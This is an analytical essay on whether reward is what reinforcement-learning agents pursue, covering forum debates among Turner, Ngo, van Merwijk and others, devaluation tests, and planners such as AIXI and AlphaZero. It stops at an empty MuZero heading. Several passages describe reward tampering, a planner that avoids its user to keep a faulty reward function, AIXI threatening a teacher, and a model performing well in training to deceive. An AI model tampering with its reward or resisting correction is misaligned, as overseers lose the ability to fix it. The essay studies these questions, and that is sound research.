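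If the robot switches to bottles, its behaviour depends on what earns reward, which is evidence against a simple reflex for collecting cans. But this doesn't show that the robot wants reward, because a robot that wanted to please its engineers might also switch if it took the new rule as evidence of what they want. If the robot keeps collecting cans, it may have a habit, or it may want cans off the floor. The experimenters could tell these apart by blocking its usual movements and seeing whether it finds another way to bin the cans. They would also need to check that the robot had understood and believed the message, like the check on what the rats ate.

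Devaluing reward itself would address Ngo's objection more directly. Experimenters could convince an agent that reward will no longer protect its other goals and see whether it stops seeking reward. If it stops, it was pursuing reward as a means. If it continues, it may want reward for its own sake, or it may have sought reward for so long that it now does so out of habit. Similar habits make the line between terminal and instrumental values fuzzy in people.

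Whether an agent pursues reward can also change during training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days before devaluing the food they worked for. Only the rats trained for 8 days were sensitive to the change. The result of a single devaluation test on an AI system might likewise apply only to the checkpoint (the saved copy of the parameters) tested.

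### What an internal representation would prove

Finding an encoding of reward inside the network would, by itself, be fairly weak evidence that the agent pursues reward, because a network can predict reward without pursuing it. A separate critic, for example, predicts return but plays no part in choosing the robot's actions. Carlsmith assumes that advanced models of every kind he considers, including those that aim at the task, will need to understand the reward process.

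Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In his terms, the brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the learned value function, which people use to judge plans, scores it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people with an alcohol addiction even take disulfiram, which Byrnes describes as essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their values. If a scan found an accurate prediction of the drug's effect in the brain of someone who avoids it, a researcher who took this as a sign that the person would take the drug would be wrong.

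To show that reward is a represented goal, researchers would need evidence that the network uses its encoding of predicted reward to choose between options. They could raise the encoded prediction for one option, change nothing else, and see whether the agent switches to it. If it does, the encoding affects the choice, though the agent might still pursue reward only as a means to something else.

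They would also have to establish what the encoding represents. If every binned can earned a reward in training, the same internal signal could represent either an upcoming reward or a can about to go in the bin, and raising it would make the option more attractive in either case. They could tell which it represents only by looking at situations where binning a can earns no reward, or where reward comes without a binned can.

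## Disputes in which the two sides mean different targets

Much of the argument over Turner's essay took place in forum comments, where people had only each other's words to go on and no system to test. Often one person used "optimization target" to mean what training selects for, while another used it to mean what the trained system pursues. Restating both positions under each meaning removes much of the disagreement, but seldom all of it.

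### Ngo's two targets

In August 2022, in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner told Richard Ngo that few people understood his points, even among professional reinforcement learning researchers. His main example was *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and others, whose thesis he thought was plainly wrong. He had spent 15 minutes looking for anyone who had objected that reward is not the optimization target and found no one.

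Ngo answered that a reinforcement-learning algorithm has one optimization target and the policy it trains has another. He avoids the phrase "the RL agent's" target because it could mean either, and he disliked Turner's title for implying that there is only one. Ngo predicted that if Turner questioned researchers using these terms, they would mostly give sensible answers, as long as they accepted that a policy can have a target.

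Ngo's two terms correspond to the selection reading and the goal reading, and they also specify whose target is meant. Even people who have drawn this distinction can use "agent" ambiguously. *Two notions of a goal*, which separates success metrics from target states, says that agents typically come to pursue target states because they optimize for a success metric. That is true if "agent" includes the learning algorithm. If it means only the trained policy, the claim implies that the policy optimizes reward, which Turner denies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, is ambiguous in the same way, because the questioner wants to know which algorithms optimize reward but also asks for conditions under which an agent does. A proof that REINFORCE converges to a high expected return would help answer the question about algorithms, but it would not show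 whether the resulting robot pursues reward.

The abstract of *Reward is enough* proposes that "the objective of maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour" with most or all of the attributes of intelligence, including perception, language and generalization. It leaves open whose objective this is. If it is the objective training selects for, the proposal means that training which pushes hard enough for return will produce these abilities, because policies that have them get more return. For example, a trash robot that looks under the table before it drives off will bin more cans, so training makes it more likely to look, even if the robot doesn't want reward.

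The formal hypothesis supports Ngo's case a little less well because it describes the agent as maximizing reward. It holds that intelligence "can be understood as subserving" the maximization of reward by an agent in its environment. But this is still a claim about what abilities are good for, and something can serve a purpose without having it as a goal, as the thread on a bottle cap serves to keep water in. Ngo was therefore right that the paper is compatible with Turner's thesis, though the wording of the hypothesis also allows readers to take it as a description of what agents want.

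Ngo also compared the dispute to a mistake someone could make about evolution. It is important to know that people do not aim at genetic fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that evolution does not optimize for fitness and that biologists who say it does are confused. He thought Turner was making the same mistake about reinforcement-learning researchers.

Turner reread the paper and found that he had misunderstood part of it. He now thought it "much less egregious", provisionally retracted his earlier comment, and admitted that he was not putting enough effort into reading other people favourably. He did not concede that Sutton and his coauthors understood the key points. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Turner suspected that Ngo would count it as understanding if someone admits, when pressed, that reward is not the policy's target. Turner wanted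 people to stop regularly making statements that conflict with that claim.

Turner and Ngo also disagree about what alignment researchers should work on, and this disagreement does not come from the ambiguity. Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means finding a reward function that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to aim at what the reward function rewards. Turner's essay advised researchers to stop looking for outer objectives that are safe to maximize and to concentrate on producing good cognition inside the agent. Ngo thought this was right in principle but misleading in practice, because improving the reward function is one of very few ways to influence that cognition.

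Turner replied that he had relatively little idea how to improve a reward function in this sense, since he didn't know which rewards produce which motives. Ngo said one doesn't need to know the full mapping. To him, it seemed a reasonable working hypothesis that rewarding an AI for lying will tend to make it less honest, even if somebody can construct exceptions. Turner accepted the common-sense version ("don't reward obvious bad things") but thought Ngo had begun with a bolder claim about amplification, which roughly means giving human evaluators AI help so they can judge behaviour they could not judge alone. Ngo answered that amplification could simply be a way to make more common-sense improvements, such as catching more lies.

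Both men are discussing how selection affects goals, but they disagree about how predictable the effect is. The two-armed policy with preferences for position and colour partly supports each of them. Rewarding left pulls strengthened the preference for left, as Ngo would expect, but a network more sensitive to colour than to position learned mostly to follow red. An engineer who didn't know about that sensitivity would have predicted the wrong preference.

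### Whether the point was new

Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's coauthors on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, told Turner that the 2019 paper already contained the essay's basic conceptual point, and asked how the essay differed. Hubinger added that the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward function. He liked the essay and thought the point worth explaining again, but he rejected Turner's belief that most alignment researchers had not understood it.

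They have a strong case when "optimization target" means the goal an agent pursues. If the base objective is distinct from the mesa-objective, and many systems have no mesa-objective, then an agent selected by reward need not pursue reward. *Utility ≠ Reward* makes this inference explicitly. Mikulik accepts that the policy is "certainly" optimised for performance on its reward function, but calls it premature to conclude that the policy is optimising for reward. His main example is humans, who he says would donate sperm or eggs much more often if they cared about replication directly.

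A policy could pursue reward even though it chooses each action without the reward signal. A gambler has no access to tonight's winnings and still pursues them, and a network that had learned to predict reward could likewise pursue what it predicted. Mikulik therefore claims too much when he argues that reward can't be the policy's objective because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". His next sentence more or less allows for a policy that pursues predicted reward, since the best he hopes for is that the policy's objective will be an accurate representation of the reward.

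He also anticipated some of Turner's practical advice. Besides inner and outer alignment, Mikulik describes an option he calls end-to-end alignment, in which researchers try to give the AI a friendly objective without first making the reward function friendly and then making the AI match it. He is drawn to concentrating on the AI's own objective and treating everything else as "merely levers". Ngo had written something similar in *AGI safety from first principles*, where he described the objective function as a powerful tool because samples drawn from it shape an agent's motivations, and not because it defines them. And in June 2022, a month before Turner's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Turner about AI, had written that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that represents that function internally and goes on pursuing it. (A loss is a score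 that training lowers, where reward is one that training raises.)

Turner replied to van Merwijk that only half of his essay was about why reward-seeking is improbable. The other half was about how reward functions and utility functions are different kinds of object, and he couldn't find this point in the 2019 paper, which calls reward an objective throughout. He also thought the paper argued mostly about which systems training selects, and seldom about what each update does inside the network. He offered to change his mind about his essay's novelty if someone showed him several earlier comments, by people he hadn't influenced, that clearly explained how reward shapes a network's computations. He could think of one, by Wei Dai. After rereading *Utility ≠ Reward*, he was "pleasantly surprised" and decided that at least some people had understood the issue better than he'd thought.

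Van Merwijk had a less flattering explanation for the dispute. One person understands something and writes it down. A second person doesn't get it from the text, works it out alone, and writes a new version that seems to add a missing insight. A third person then does the same with the second version. He suspected that Turner was the second person, and he pointed to Turner's complaint that people kept making the mistake after Turner had explained it. If their repeating the mistake shows that they never understood, it also shows that Turner's explanation hadn't worked either.

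The two sides therefore agree about what agents pursue, and Turner was not the first to say it. It is less clear whether he was the first to describe the mechanism. Van Merwijk insisted that he and his coauthors had understood it explicitly and that their account of deception depended on it. In that account, a model with its own goal realizes that training will change it if it performs badly, so it performs well. Training then strengthens the computations that produce the deception. Van Merwijk argued that nobody could follow this account without thinking of updates as Turner does, but he granted that the paper might not have communicated the idea well.

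### Is reward an "objective"?

To find out whether the dispute was only about terminology, van Merwijk wrote two descriptions of a reward function. In one, reward is an objective function, but it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already performs, and it does not encode the model's goal. The other is the same except that reward is *not* an objective function. He asked Turner what difference the change made to how the system works.

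Turner didn't name one. He answered that "objective" doesn't convey the mechanism, and compared using it to calling a blue cake red. Both men were relying on an account of updates that Turner withdrew in November 2022. Correcting it doesn't affect van Merwijk's question, because the two descriptions still predict the same behaviour when both are revised so that reward acts only through parameter updates.

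The comparison with the cake is unfair to van Merwijk, because in mathematics an objective is whatever quantity a procedure tries to raise or lower. For REINFORCE that is the expected return $J(\theta)$, which assigns a number to every setting of the parameters. Turner could correctly make the narrower point that the reward function assigns numbers to events, such as a can landing in the bin, and cannot rank policies until somebody also specifies the environment and how to add up the rewards. Suppose the trash robot has time either to bin one can at step 1 or to bin three cans together at step 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the single can is worth 0.9 and the three cans are worth about 0.36, so training favours the single can. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 0.99 and about 2.45, so training favours the three. Changing the discount factor changes the objective even though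 the reward function stays the same. "Base objective" is therefore a good name for expected return and a loose one for the reward function.

Van Merwijk gave two reasons for keeping the word. The first is that a selection process, such as evolution or a learning algorithm, can be thought of as having an objective and choosing imperfectly. This is the selection reading. The second is that the objective can be thought of as encoding the task people have in mind. This fits neither reading, since it is about whether the reward function expresses what its designers want. Hubinger seems to have had this second reason in mind when he wrote that reward functions "often are structured as objectives", and Turner took him to mean that people try to express their wishes by giving more reward to more desirable states. Hubinger also pointed out that one could build a reward maximizer directly with access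 to something like AIXI, which is the exception Turner had already set aside.

Turner himself separated these meanings in *Four usages of loss in AI*, which he intended to apply to reward as well. He accepts using "loss" for either the computation that runs on the machine or the mathematical function that the computation implements. He would drop all talk of a loss function being "aligned with" a human goal or "representing" one. He permits describing an agent as wanting low loss as shorthand, but asks people to specify what the agent wants, because an agent that wants a small number in a certain memory register is very different from one that wants its predictions to come true.

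He shows what is wrong with the phrase "aligned with" by imagining someone who claims to have a loss function aligned with the goal of writing good novels. This could mean that an agent can get a low loss only by actually writing a good novel. It could mean that, in some idealized version of the learning problem, the loss is lowest for text of the kind found in good novels. Or it could mean that training a particular network on this loss will produce a model that people can easily prompt to write a good novel. If the judge is inattentive, the first claim could be false while the second is true. The third depends on the network and the data as well as the loss.

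The discussion of *The loss function doesn't capture what you really want* contains a blunter version of the objection. The objector argues that reward functions are not the right type of thing to be goals. He asks what it could mean for a reward function to "capture" what people want from a tic-tac-toe program, apart from the observation that training on it produces programs that play well and do nothing else. A deceptive program could play perfect tic-tac-toe in training and then do something terrible after release. When asked what type of thing human desires are, the objector replies that he doesn't know, but that they are not the same type of thing as a loss function.

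This shows that a reward function isn't a desire, but not that it never records one. A shopping list isn't a desire either, and people still use it to find out what somebody wants. Turner's better argument is that an accurate record doesn't ensure that the trained system will want what is on it, and neither Hubinger nor van Merwijk disputes that. A reader of *Four usages of loss in AI* made a reasonable case for keeping such words anyway, because a provisional term like "alignment" is helpful when nobody yet knows exactly what it means.

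An argument from outside this dispute also supports keeping some name for what learning optimizes. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx objects that the view that reward in people and animals comes from their goals leads to a regress. People acquire new terminal goals, presumably by learning, but learning needs an optimization target. If that target must be a terminal goal, then the origin of that goal needs explaining too. The regress stops if the target of learning can be something other than a goal of the learner, which is what van Merwijk means by an objective. De Font Reaulx proposes that biological reward signals provide evidence about some further quantity, which gives reward more content than Turner's "cognition-updater" does.

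The remaining dispute is about whether to call reward an objective and how doing so affects people's reasoning. Turner thinks that people who use this wording will reason badly about what training produces. Van Merwijk uses it and says that it has not led him to reason badly.

### Turner and Bengio

Turner reported a sharper disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Turner questioned him about a slide from his talk at an alignment workshop and, by Turner's account, Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed. They talked again after the session, and Turner sent him the essay, but it did not persuade him. This is only Turner's account, and Bengio might describe the exchange differently.

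A reader of Turner's report suggested that Turner and Bengio had misunderstood each other. Perhaps Bengio meant that training searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the policy need not adopt the reward function as its own goal. If so, Bengio was giving the selection reading and Turner was denying the goal reading, so they did not disagree.

Turner's wording gives this suggestion some support. He describes the mistake as the belief that "RL 'agents' will maximize reward", or that "The point of RL is to select for high reward", as if these were the same error. But the first is a prediction about trained systems, while the second is close to a description of REINFORCE, and Turner himself agreed in the essay that training implicitly selects for high cumulative reward. If he attacked both at once from the audience at a workshop, anyone who held only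 the second belief would naturally have been incredulous.

Turner rejected the suggestion. He was "pretty sure" that Bengio was talking about trained policies, and had claimed very confidently that they would by default maximize reward even in situations they hadn't met in training. Bengio's next slide cited *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which is about what a very capable agent would do, not how training adjusts one. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to clarify or retreat from these claims in a way that didn't fit the slides, which left Turner unsure what Bengio thought overall.

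The citation is the best evidence for Turner's interpretation. However, if Bengio was thinking of the idealized agents in the cited paper, his claim might be true of them but not of a policy trained by REINFORCE.

"Maximize reward outside training" is also ambiguous even when the subject is clearly the policy. A robot that keeps throwing away trash in an unfamiliar kitchen is doing what the old reward function would have scored highly. One could call that maximizing reward, though the robot might still ignore the button. Bengio would contradict Turner only if he expected the robot to choose the button over the trash. If Turner reported him correctly, he probably did expect something like that, in which case they really disagree about what training produces. Turner's account isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

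Turner pursued the matter as much for political reasons as for technical ones. Bengio has considerable influence on AI policy, and Turner didn't want policymakers to become suspicious of a family of training methods because its inventors happened to choose words like "reward" and "agent".

### A target in the researchers' heads

The forum post *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* seems from its title to contradict Turner, but its author accepts most of what Turner claims. The author would state the claim more narrowly, saying that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function, and finds this version more obvious and less interesting.

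The title refers to capabilities researchers, who try to make AI systems more capable. They are agents in the ordinary sense, and the post describes them as pursuing the goal of building systems that maximize a reward function. A hand-written program that wins one Atari game would earn a high score but interest nobody, so they also look for methods that use little data and computing power, or that work on many different games without redesign. The post gives Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method, as an example of a very general one.

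This places the target in neither the algorithm nor the policy. The post includes a thought experiment in which the designers, the algorithm and the policy each have a different target. Alien scientists hold a human captive and train him to complete sentences in their language. Whenever his answer differs from the answer key, they operate on his brain to make the right answer more likely next time. One day the instructor leaves the key where the captive can see it. He copies from it, making an occasional deliberate mistake to avoid suspicion. The aliens are pleased and put him to work, where he either predicts alien text badly or rebels. The aliens wanted a good predictor, their procedure selected for agreement with the key, and the captive wanted the surgery to stop.

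As worded, the two titles do not contradict each other. Researchers' aims for a system are not direct evidence of what the system tries to do, just as the aliens' hopes were not evidence about the captive. But the post's author also makes a prediction that people could dispute. Other researchers had trained a policy to find cheese in mazes, using an algorithm that only needed to be good enough to give them something to study. Dreamer's developers were trying much harder to build a maximizer, so the author guesses that a policy trained with Dreamer would look more like a maximizer of the reward for finding cheese than theirs did.

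The writer of one reply, apparently Turner, recalls concluding that this pressure from human designers was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. He says he might take up a bet. He also agrees that he has been imprecise in calling policy networks "agents", and says he intends to write against the habit.

A better algorithm would help where the original policy failed through incompetence. It would help less if the cheese always lay in the same corner during training, because going to the corner and going to the cheese would then earn identical returns. Even a policy that reliably found the cheese wherever it was would "look like" a maximizer of the reward function without giving anyone reason to think it pursued reward, since it might be pursuing only the cheese.

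### Granting the distinction and reasoning without it

Turner and some of those who agree with him think Ngo's terminology does not fully resolve these disagreements, because not all of them are about words. In their experience, people readily accept the distinction when asked, then go back to reasoning as if it did not hold.

Turner's evidence that researchers mistake reward for what an agent pursues is mostly private. He described a senior researcher who, when asked what a particular training scenario would produce, made the mistake explicitly and later acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make it some time after discussing the essay with him. A commenter in the thread, who wasn't convinced that "base objective" is a bad term, also reported often having to explain that reward may not be the optimization target. The commenter thought people understood the idea but that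 it "mostly hasn't propagated" into other parts of their thinking about alignment.

Van Merwijk's testimony is stronger evidence because he was arguing against Turner. Yet he was surprised that people who had read *Risks from Learned Optimization* still took seriously certain stories about AIs seizing their own reward, and he too had been correcting such people for a while. He said that, in the generic case, one shouldn't expect this behaviour unless the training environment contained an opportunity for it. He and Turner had encountered the same error, though they disagreed about who had explained the point first and in which words.

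The error is to conclude that a capable enough robot will try to seize the button merely because training selects for reward. That conclusion needs a further premise about which goals the selection produces. The gap is hard to notice because the phrase "optimization target" can appear in both the premise and the conclusion. Turner has also asked whether researchers in the 1990s worked out how PPO would affect the huge language models of 2026 before they began saying that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward. A reader pointed out that they could not have, because PPO dates from 2017. That description of reinforcement learning is much older than the systems people now apply it to, so its familiarity is not evidence about those systems.

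Not everyone who uses the phrase has made the error. Some people supply the missing premise, as Paul Christiano does when he argues that policies selected for doing well across many environments can be expected to do well in others. Another reader, who doubted that he and Turner disagreed much about reinforcement learning, complained that he felt he had to walk "on eggshells" and use long-winded language to avoid being taken for one of the confused. He proposed that people police arguments rather than language. If someone's wording has led to a bad inference, a critic should be able to replace the wording and show where the argument fails.

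That seems the fairer rule, and it is also the more useful one, because it separates the people who skipped a step from those who have an argument for it. Turner, for his part, later regretted having written the essay with so much in-group terminology, which he thought had limited its reach. Applied to sentences from these disputes, the rule gives the following results:

| Speaker | Sentence, in brief | Meaning of the target | What remains in dispute |
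|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | The algorithm and the policy have different targets | Both readings, kept apart | How reliably better rewards produce better goals |
| Van Merwijk | The 2019 paper already contained the point | Goal reading | Whether anyone had clearly explained what updates do |
| Hubinger | Reward functions are often structured as objectives | What designers want to express | Whether calling reward an objective leads people astray |
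| Bengio, as Turner reports him | Trained policies maximize reward by default | Goal reading, if the report is right | Whether they do |
| *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* | Capabilities researchers aim at reward | What designers try to build | Whether stronger algorithms produce policies that care about reward |

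## How a planner uses reward when it chooses an action

A frozen policy trained by REINFORCE behaves the same way when the reward changes, because it doesn't use reward to choose actions. An explicit planner can change its next action immediately, without training, because engineers have written reward or an estimate of it into its rule for choosing actions. AIXI, which Turner set aside as an exception, is a planner of this kind. However, planners get the number they maximize from different sources, and some respond to a change in reward almost as slowly as a trained policy does.

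### The decision rule

An explicit planner predicts what would follow from each action, scores the predictions and takes the action with the best score. Suppose a planner can try only one of two doors, and its reward function gives 1 for every coin it picks up. Door A leads to a single coin, and door B leads to a closed chest that holds three coins with probability 0.4 and is otherwise empty. The expected reward is 1 for door A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for door B, so the planner takes B.

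In symbols, the planner in situation $s$ picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where "arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the predicted probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$, $R(s')$ is the reward on arriving there, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s')$ is the return to expect afterwards. For door A, $R$ is 1 and $V$ is 0. For door B, $R$ is 0, since nobody gets a coin for entering the room, and $V$ is 1.2. With no discounting B wins. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it drops to 0.96, because the coins come a step later, and the planner takes A.

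Now the engineers reduce the number of coins in the chest from three to two and enter the change in the planner's model. Door B is now worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the planner switches to A the next time it chooses. Its parameters haven't changed, and it didn't have to open the chest and find fewer coins first. It behaves like the mice that pressed less for a drink they had already had their fill of.

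The change affects the planner's choice only if the planner's model includes it. If the engineers secretly removed the coin, the model would still contain three coins and the planner would still take B. The planner chooses based on predicted reward, and the prediction can be wrong.

### When a stored value replaces the search

The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. In a game with 30 possible moves per turn, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves. Most planners therefore stop after a few steps and use a stored estimate of $V$ for everything beyond that point.

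Suppose the agent has visited the room many times and has stored a value of 1.2 for it. The engineers then reduce the chest's contents to two coins. A planner that searches two steps deep simulates opening the chest, computes 0.8 and takes A. A planner that searches only one step deep stops its search at the doorway, uses the stored value of 1.2 and takes B.

The planner will keep taking B until something corrects the stored value. If it learns by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate will on average fall below 1 after seven visits. Until then it would fail a devaluation test, even though it always chooses the action with the highest expected return. Planning therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent responds immediately to a change in reward. The one-step planner responds immediately to changes within its search, but it responds to changes beyond that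 only through learning.

### A door to the reward register

Another door, C, has no coins behind it, only a terminal from which the agent can set its reward register (the place in memory that holds its reward) to 10. The value of C depends on what $R$ stands for in the decision rule.

A signal planner predicts the numbers that will arrive in the register. It predicts 10 for door C and 1.2 for door B, so it takes C. A function planner predicts what the world will be like and scores that world with the reward function it has now. For door C, it predicts a world in which the register reads 10 and the agent has no coins. Its present function counts coins, so it scores C at 0 and takes B.

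Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express this difference in a single subscript. At time $k$, the two planners maximize the expected values of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{(signal)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{(present function)}.$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $m$ is the last time step, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$. A signal planner can increase its sum by changing $\Theta_t$. A function planner scores every future state with $\Theta_k$, which is already fixed when it acts. Correspondingly, in the paper's pseudo-code, the standard agent's model predicts rewards, while the alternative's model predicts states and a separate line applies the current reward function to them.

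The idea is older than that paper, which credits Jürgen Schmidhuber and Daniel Dewey among others. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposes agents that learn what to value instead. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from experience. To choose an action, the agent scores every possible future history with each utility function, weighted by how probable that history would make the function. If the agent is unsure whether people want coins or gems, a future with a 10 in the register but no coins or gems scores zero under both functions.

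Dewey's premise holds for signal planners, which are built to maximize expected reward, but not for a policy trained by REINFORCE, whose update rule does not determine what the policy aims at. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a reinforcement-learning agent, in a footnote, as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. Their claim that a "standard RL agent" may have a reason to tamper with its reward function is therefore about signal planners and follows from that definition.

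Scoring by the present function has side effects of its own. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, and the agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on two other tiles. They work out what the best possible agent of each type would do:

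- A signal planner sets both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.
- A function planner that foresees how a corrected function would change its later actions walks around the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks.
- A function planner that plans as if its later actions would still follow the present function has no reason to avoid the user. It gets corrected and gathers diamonds, as people intended.

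So a planner that gives door C nothing may still resist having its reward function repaired.

These results also depend on assumptions, including that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the engineers in the door example give five coins to any agent whose register reads 10, even a function planner that only counts coins takes door C to get them. Input tampering, such as holding a photograph of coins up to a camera, is another way around the safeguard. Everitt and colleagues treat it separately, with the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving. One remedy they discuss is to score what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows, since an agent that holds up a photograph of coins can still know that it has none.

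### Value iteration

Value iteration is the simplest standard planning algorithm. Engineers supply a complete model, including the probability of each result and the reward for it, and the algorithm computes the value of every situation. It starts by setting every value to 0. Then it replaces each value with the highest expected total that any action could achieve, adding the immediate reward to the discounted old value of the next situation. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

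With doors A and B, the first pass sets the room's value to 1.2, from the chest. It sets the hall's value to 1, from door A, because this pass uses the room's old value of 0. The second pass raises the hall's value to 1.2, through door B. The third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops, and an agent in the hall takes door B.

The reward function is an input to this calculation, like the floor plan, so the environment doesn't have to deliver any reward while the agent plans. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement learning as extending this kind of planning to cases where nobody has specified the transition and reward models. If the engineers change the chest and run value iteration again, the agent switches to A. But if they keep the old table of values and the agent only looks up its action, it takes B, like the one-step planner.

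Even with a known model, what happens at door C depends on the reward the engineers write down for it. If they write 10, because the register will read 10, they have built a signal planner. If they write 0, because there are no coins, they have built a function planner that uses the same algorithm.

### AIXI

AIXI has no such model to start with. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that could face any environment a computer program can describe. At each step $k$ it acts and then receives a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rule for its choice of action that amounts to this:

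$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big(r_k + \dots + r_m\big)\, W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) \,=\, x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second line gives the weight $W$ of a whole history, where $x_{1:m}$ stands for all the percepts from step 1 to step $m$ and $a_{1:m}$ for all the actions. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it on AIXI's actions. A program counts only if it reproduces the percepts so far and generates the future being considered. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and short programs dominate. The large brackets in the first line contain the quantity to maximize, the sum of rewards from now until AIXI's lifetime ends at step $m$.

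AIXI has to work out the probability that the chest is full, instead of being given a figure like 0.4. It does this by weighing the programs that fit its experience, with shorter programs getting more weight. Suppose only two programs fit, one with three coins in the chest and one with an empty chest. If they are equally long, the probability of a full chest is 0.5, so door B is worth 1.5 and AIXI takes it. If the empty-chest program is two bits shorter, it gets four times the weight, which lowers the probability of a full chest to 0.2. Door B is then worth 0.6, and AIXI takes door A.

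The alternating maxima and sums in the first line let AIXI react to what it sees. Suppose a label on the chest shows whether it is full, and AIXI can take either the chest or the one loose coin on a table beside it, but not both. AIXI can read the label before choosing, so with the original probabilities the room is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. An agent that had to choose before entering could expect at most 1.2.

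In this formula, predicted rewards determine which action AIXI takes, and past rewards are evidence about which program is the environment. Neither function is reinforcement. If AIXI opens door A and gets the reward of 1 that every remaining program had predicted, its beliefs about the doors don't change, whereas REINFORCE with no baseline would have made opening door A more probable.

AIXI is a signal planner because $r_k$ arrives from outside as part of the percept, and AIXI has no function that counts coins. If the programs that fit its experience imply that door C will put a 10 in its reward channel, it takes C, provided that nothing worse follows. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restricts the agent's rewards to the range from 0 to 1. That rules out a 10, but the agent could still set the channel to its maximum at every step.

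Hutter thinks that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably not "take drugs", by which he means hacking its reward system, because it would die and collect little reward in the long run. For example, if door C delivers 10 and then destroys the agent, while door B yields 1.2 in each of nine or more rounds, AIXI takes B, because nine rounds are worth 10.8. But AIXI would avoid C only because it would lose later reward, and that reason would disappear if it could fill the register without dying. Hutter qualifies his answer by citing Ring and Orseau, who described a "delusion box" that gives an agent control over its own inputs. He also lists manipulating or threatening a teacher to get more reward as a likely behaviour.

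Nobody can run AIXI. Hutter calls it a definition rather than an algorithm, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that computing the expectations accurately would be infeasible even if the program weights were known. Programmers have built rough approximations, one of which learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI is also optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent gets a higher average reward over all computable environments when simpler ones count for more, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

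### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the board-game program, plans with a perfect model because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does. It can't search to the end of most games, so it relies on a learned value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end.

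Before each move, AlphaZero runs simulations (800 per move during training). Each starts at the current position and follows moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not evaluated, the network estimates its value, $v$, and the program averages $v$ into the value of every move along the way. In a match, AlphaZero then plays the most visited move, which normally has a high average value.

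AlphaZero uses the true result of a game in two places. During training, the rules score each finished game as −1, 0 or +1, and the learning algorithm moves $v$ towards that score. The algorithm also trains the move probabilities to match the search's visit counts, so the result affects them only indirectly. During search, when a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses the score from the rules instead of the network's estimate. The earlier program AlphaGo also played quick, partly random games to the end from positions in its search, and used their results to judge those positions. AlphaZero doesn't use these rollouts, so in the opening almost everything it maximizes is a learned estimate.

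Suppose that engineers reverse the scoring after training, so that delivering checkmate loses the game. When AlphaZero is one move from checkmate, its simulations reach the end of the game and return −1, so it avoids the move. Twenty moves earlier, every simulation stops before the end and uses the network's value estimate, which still reflects the old scoring, so AlphaZero plays toward a checkmate that it will later avoid. In the example with the doors, AlphaZero would be a two-step planner near the chest and a one-step planner everywhere else.

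AlphaZero has no equivalent of door C because its model contains only legal moves, and no legal move changes how the rules score a game. Predicting the reward signal and applying the present reward function therefore give the same result.

### MuZero

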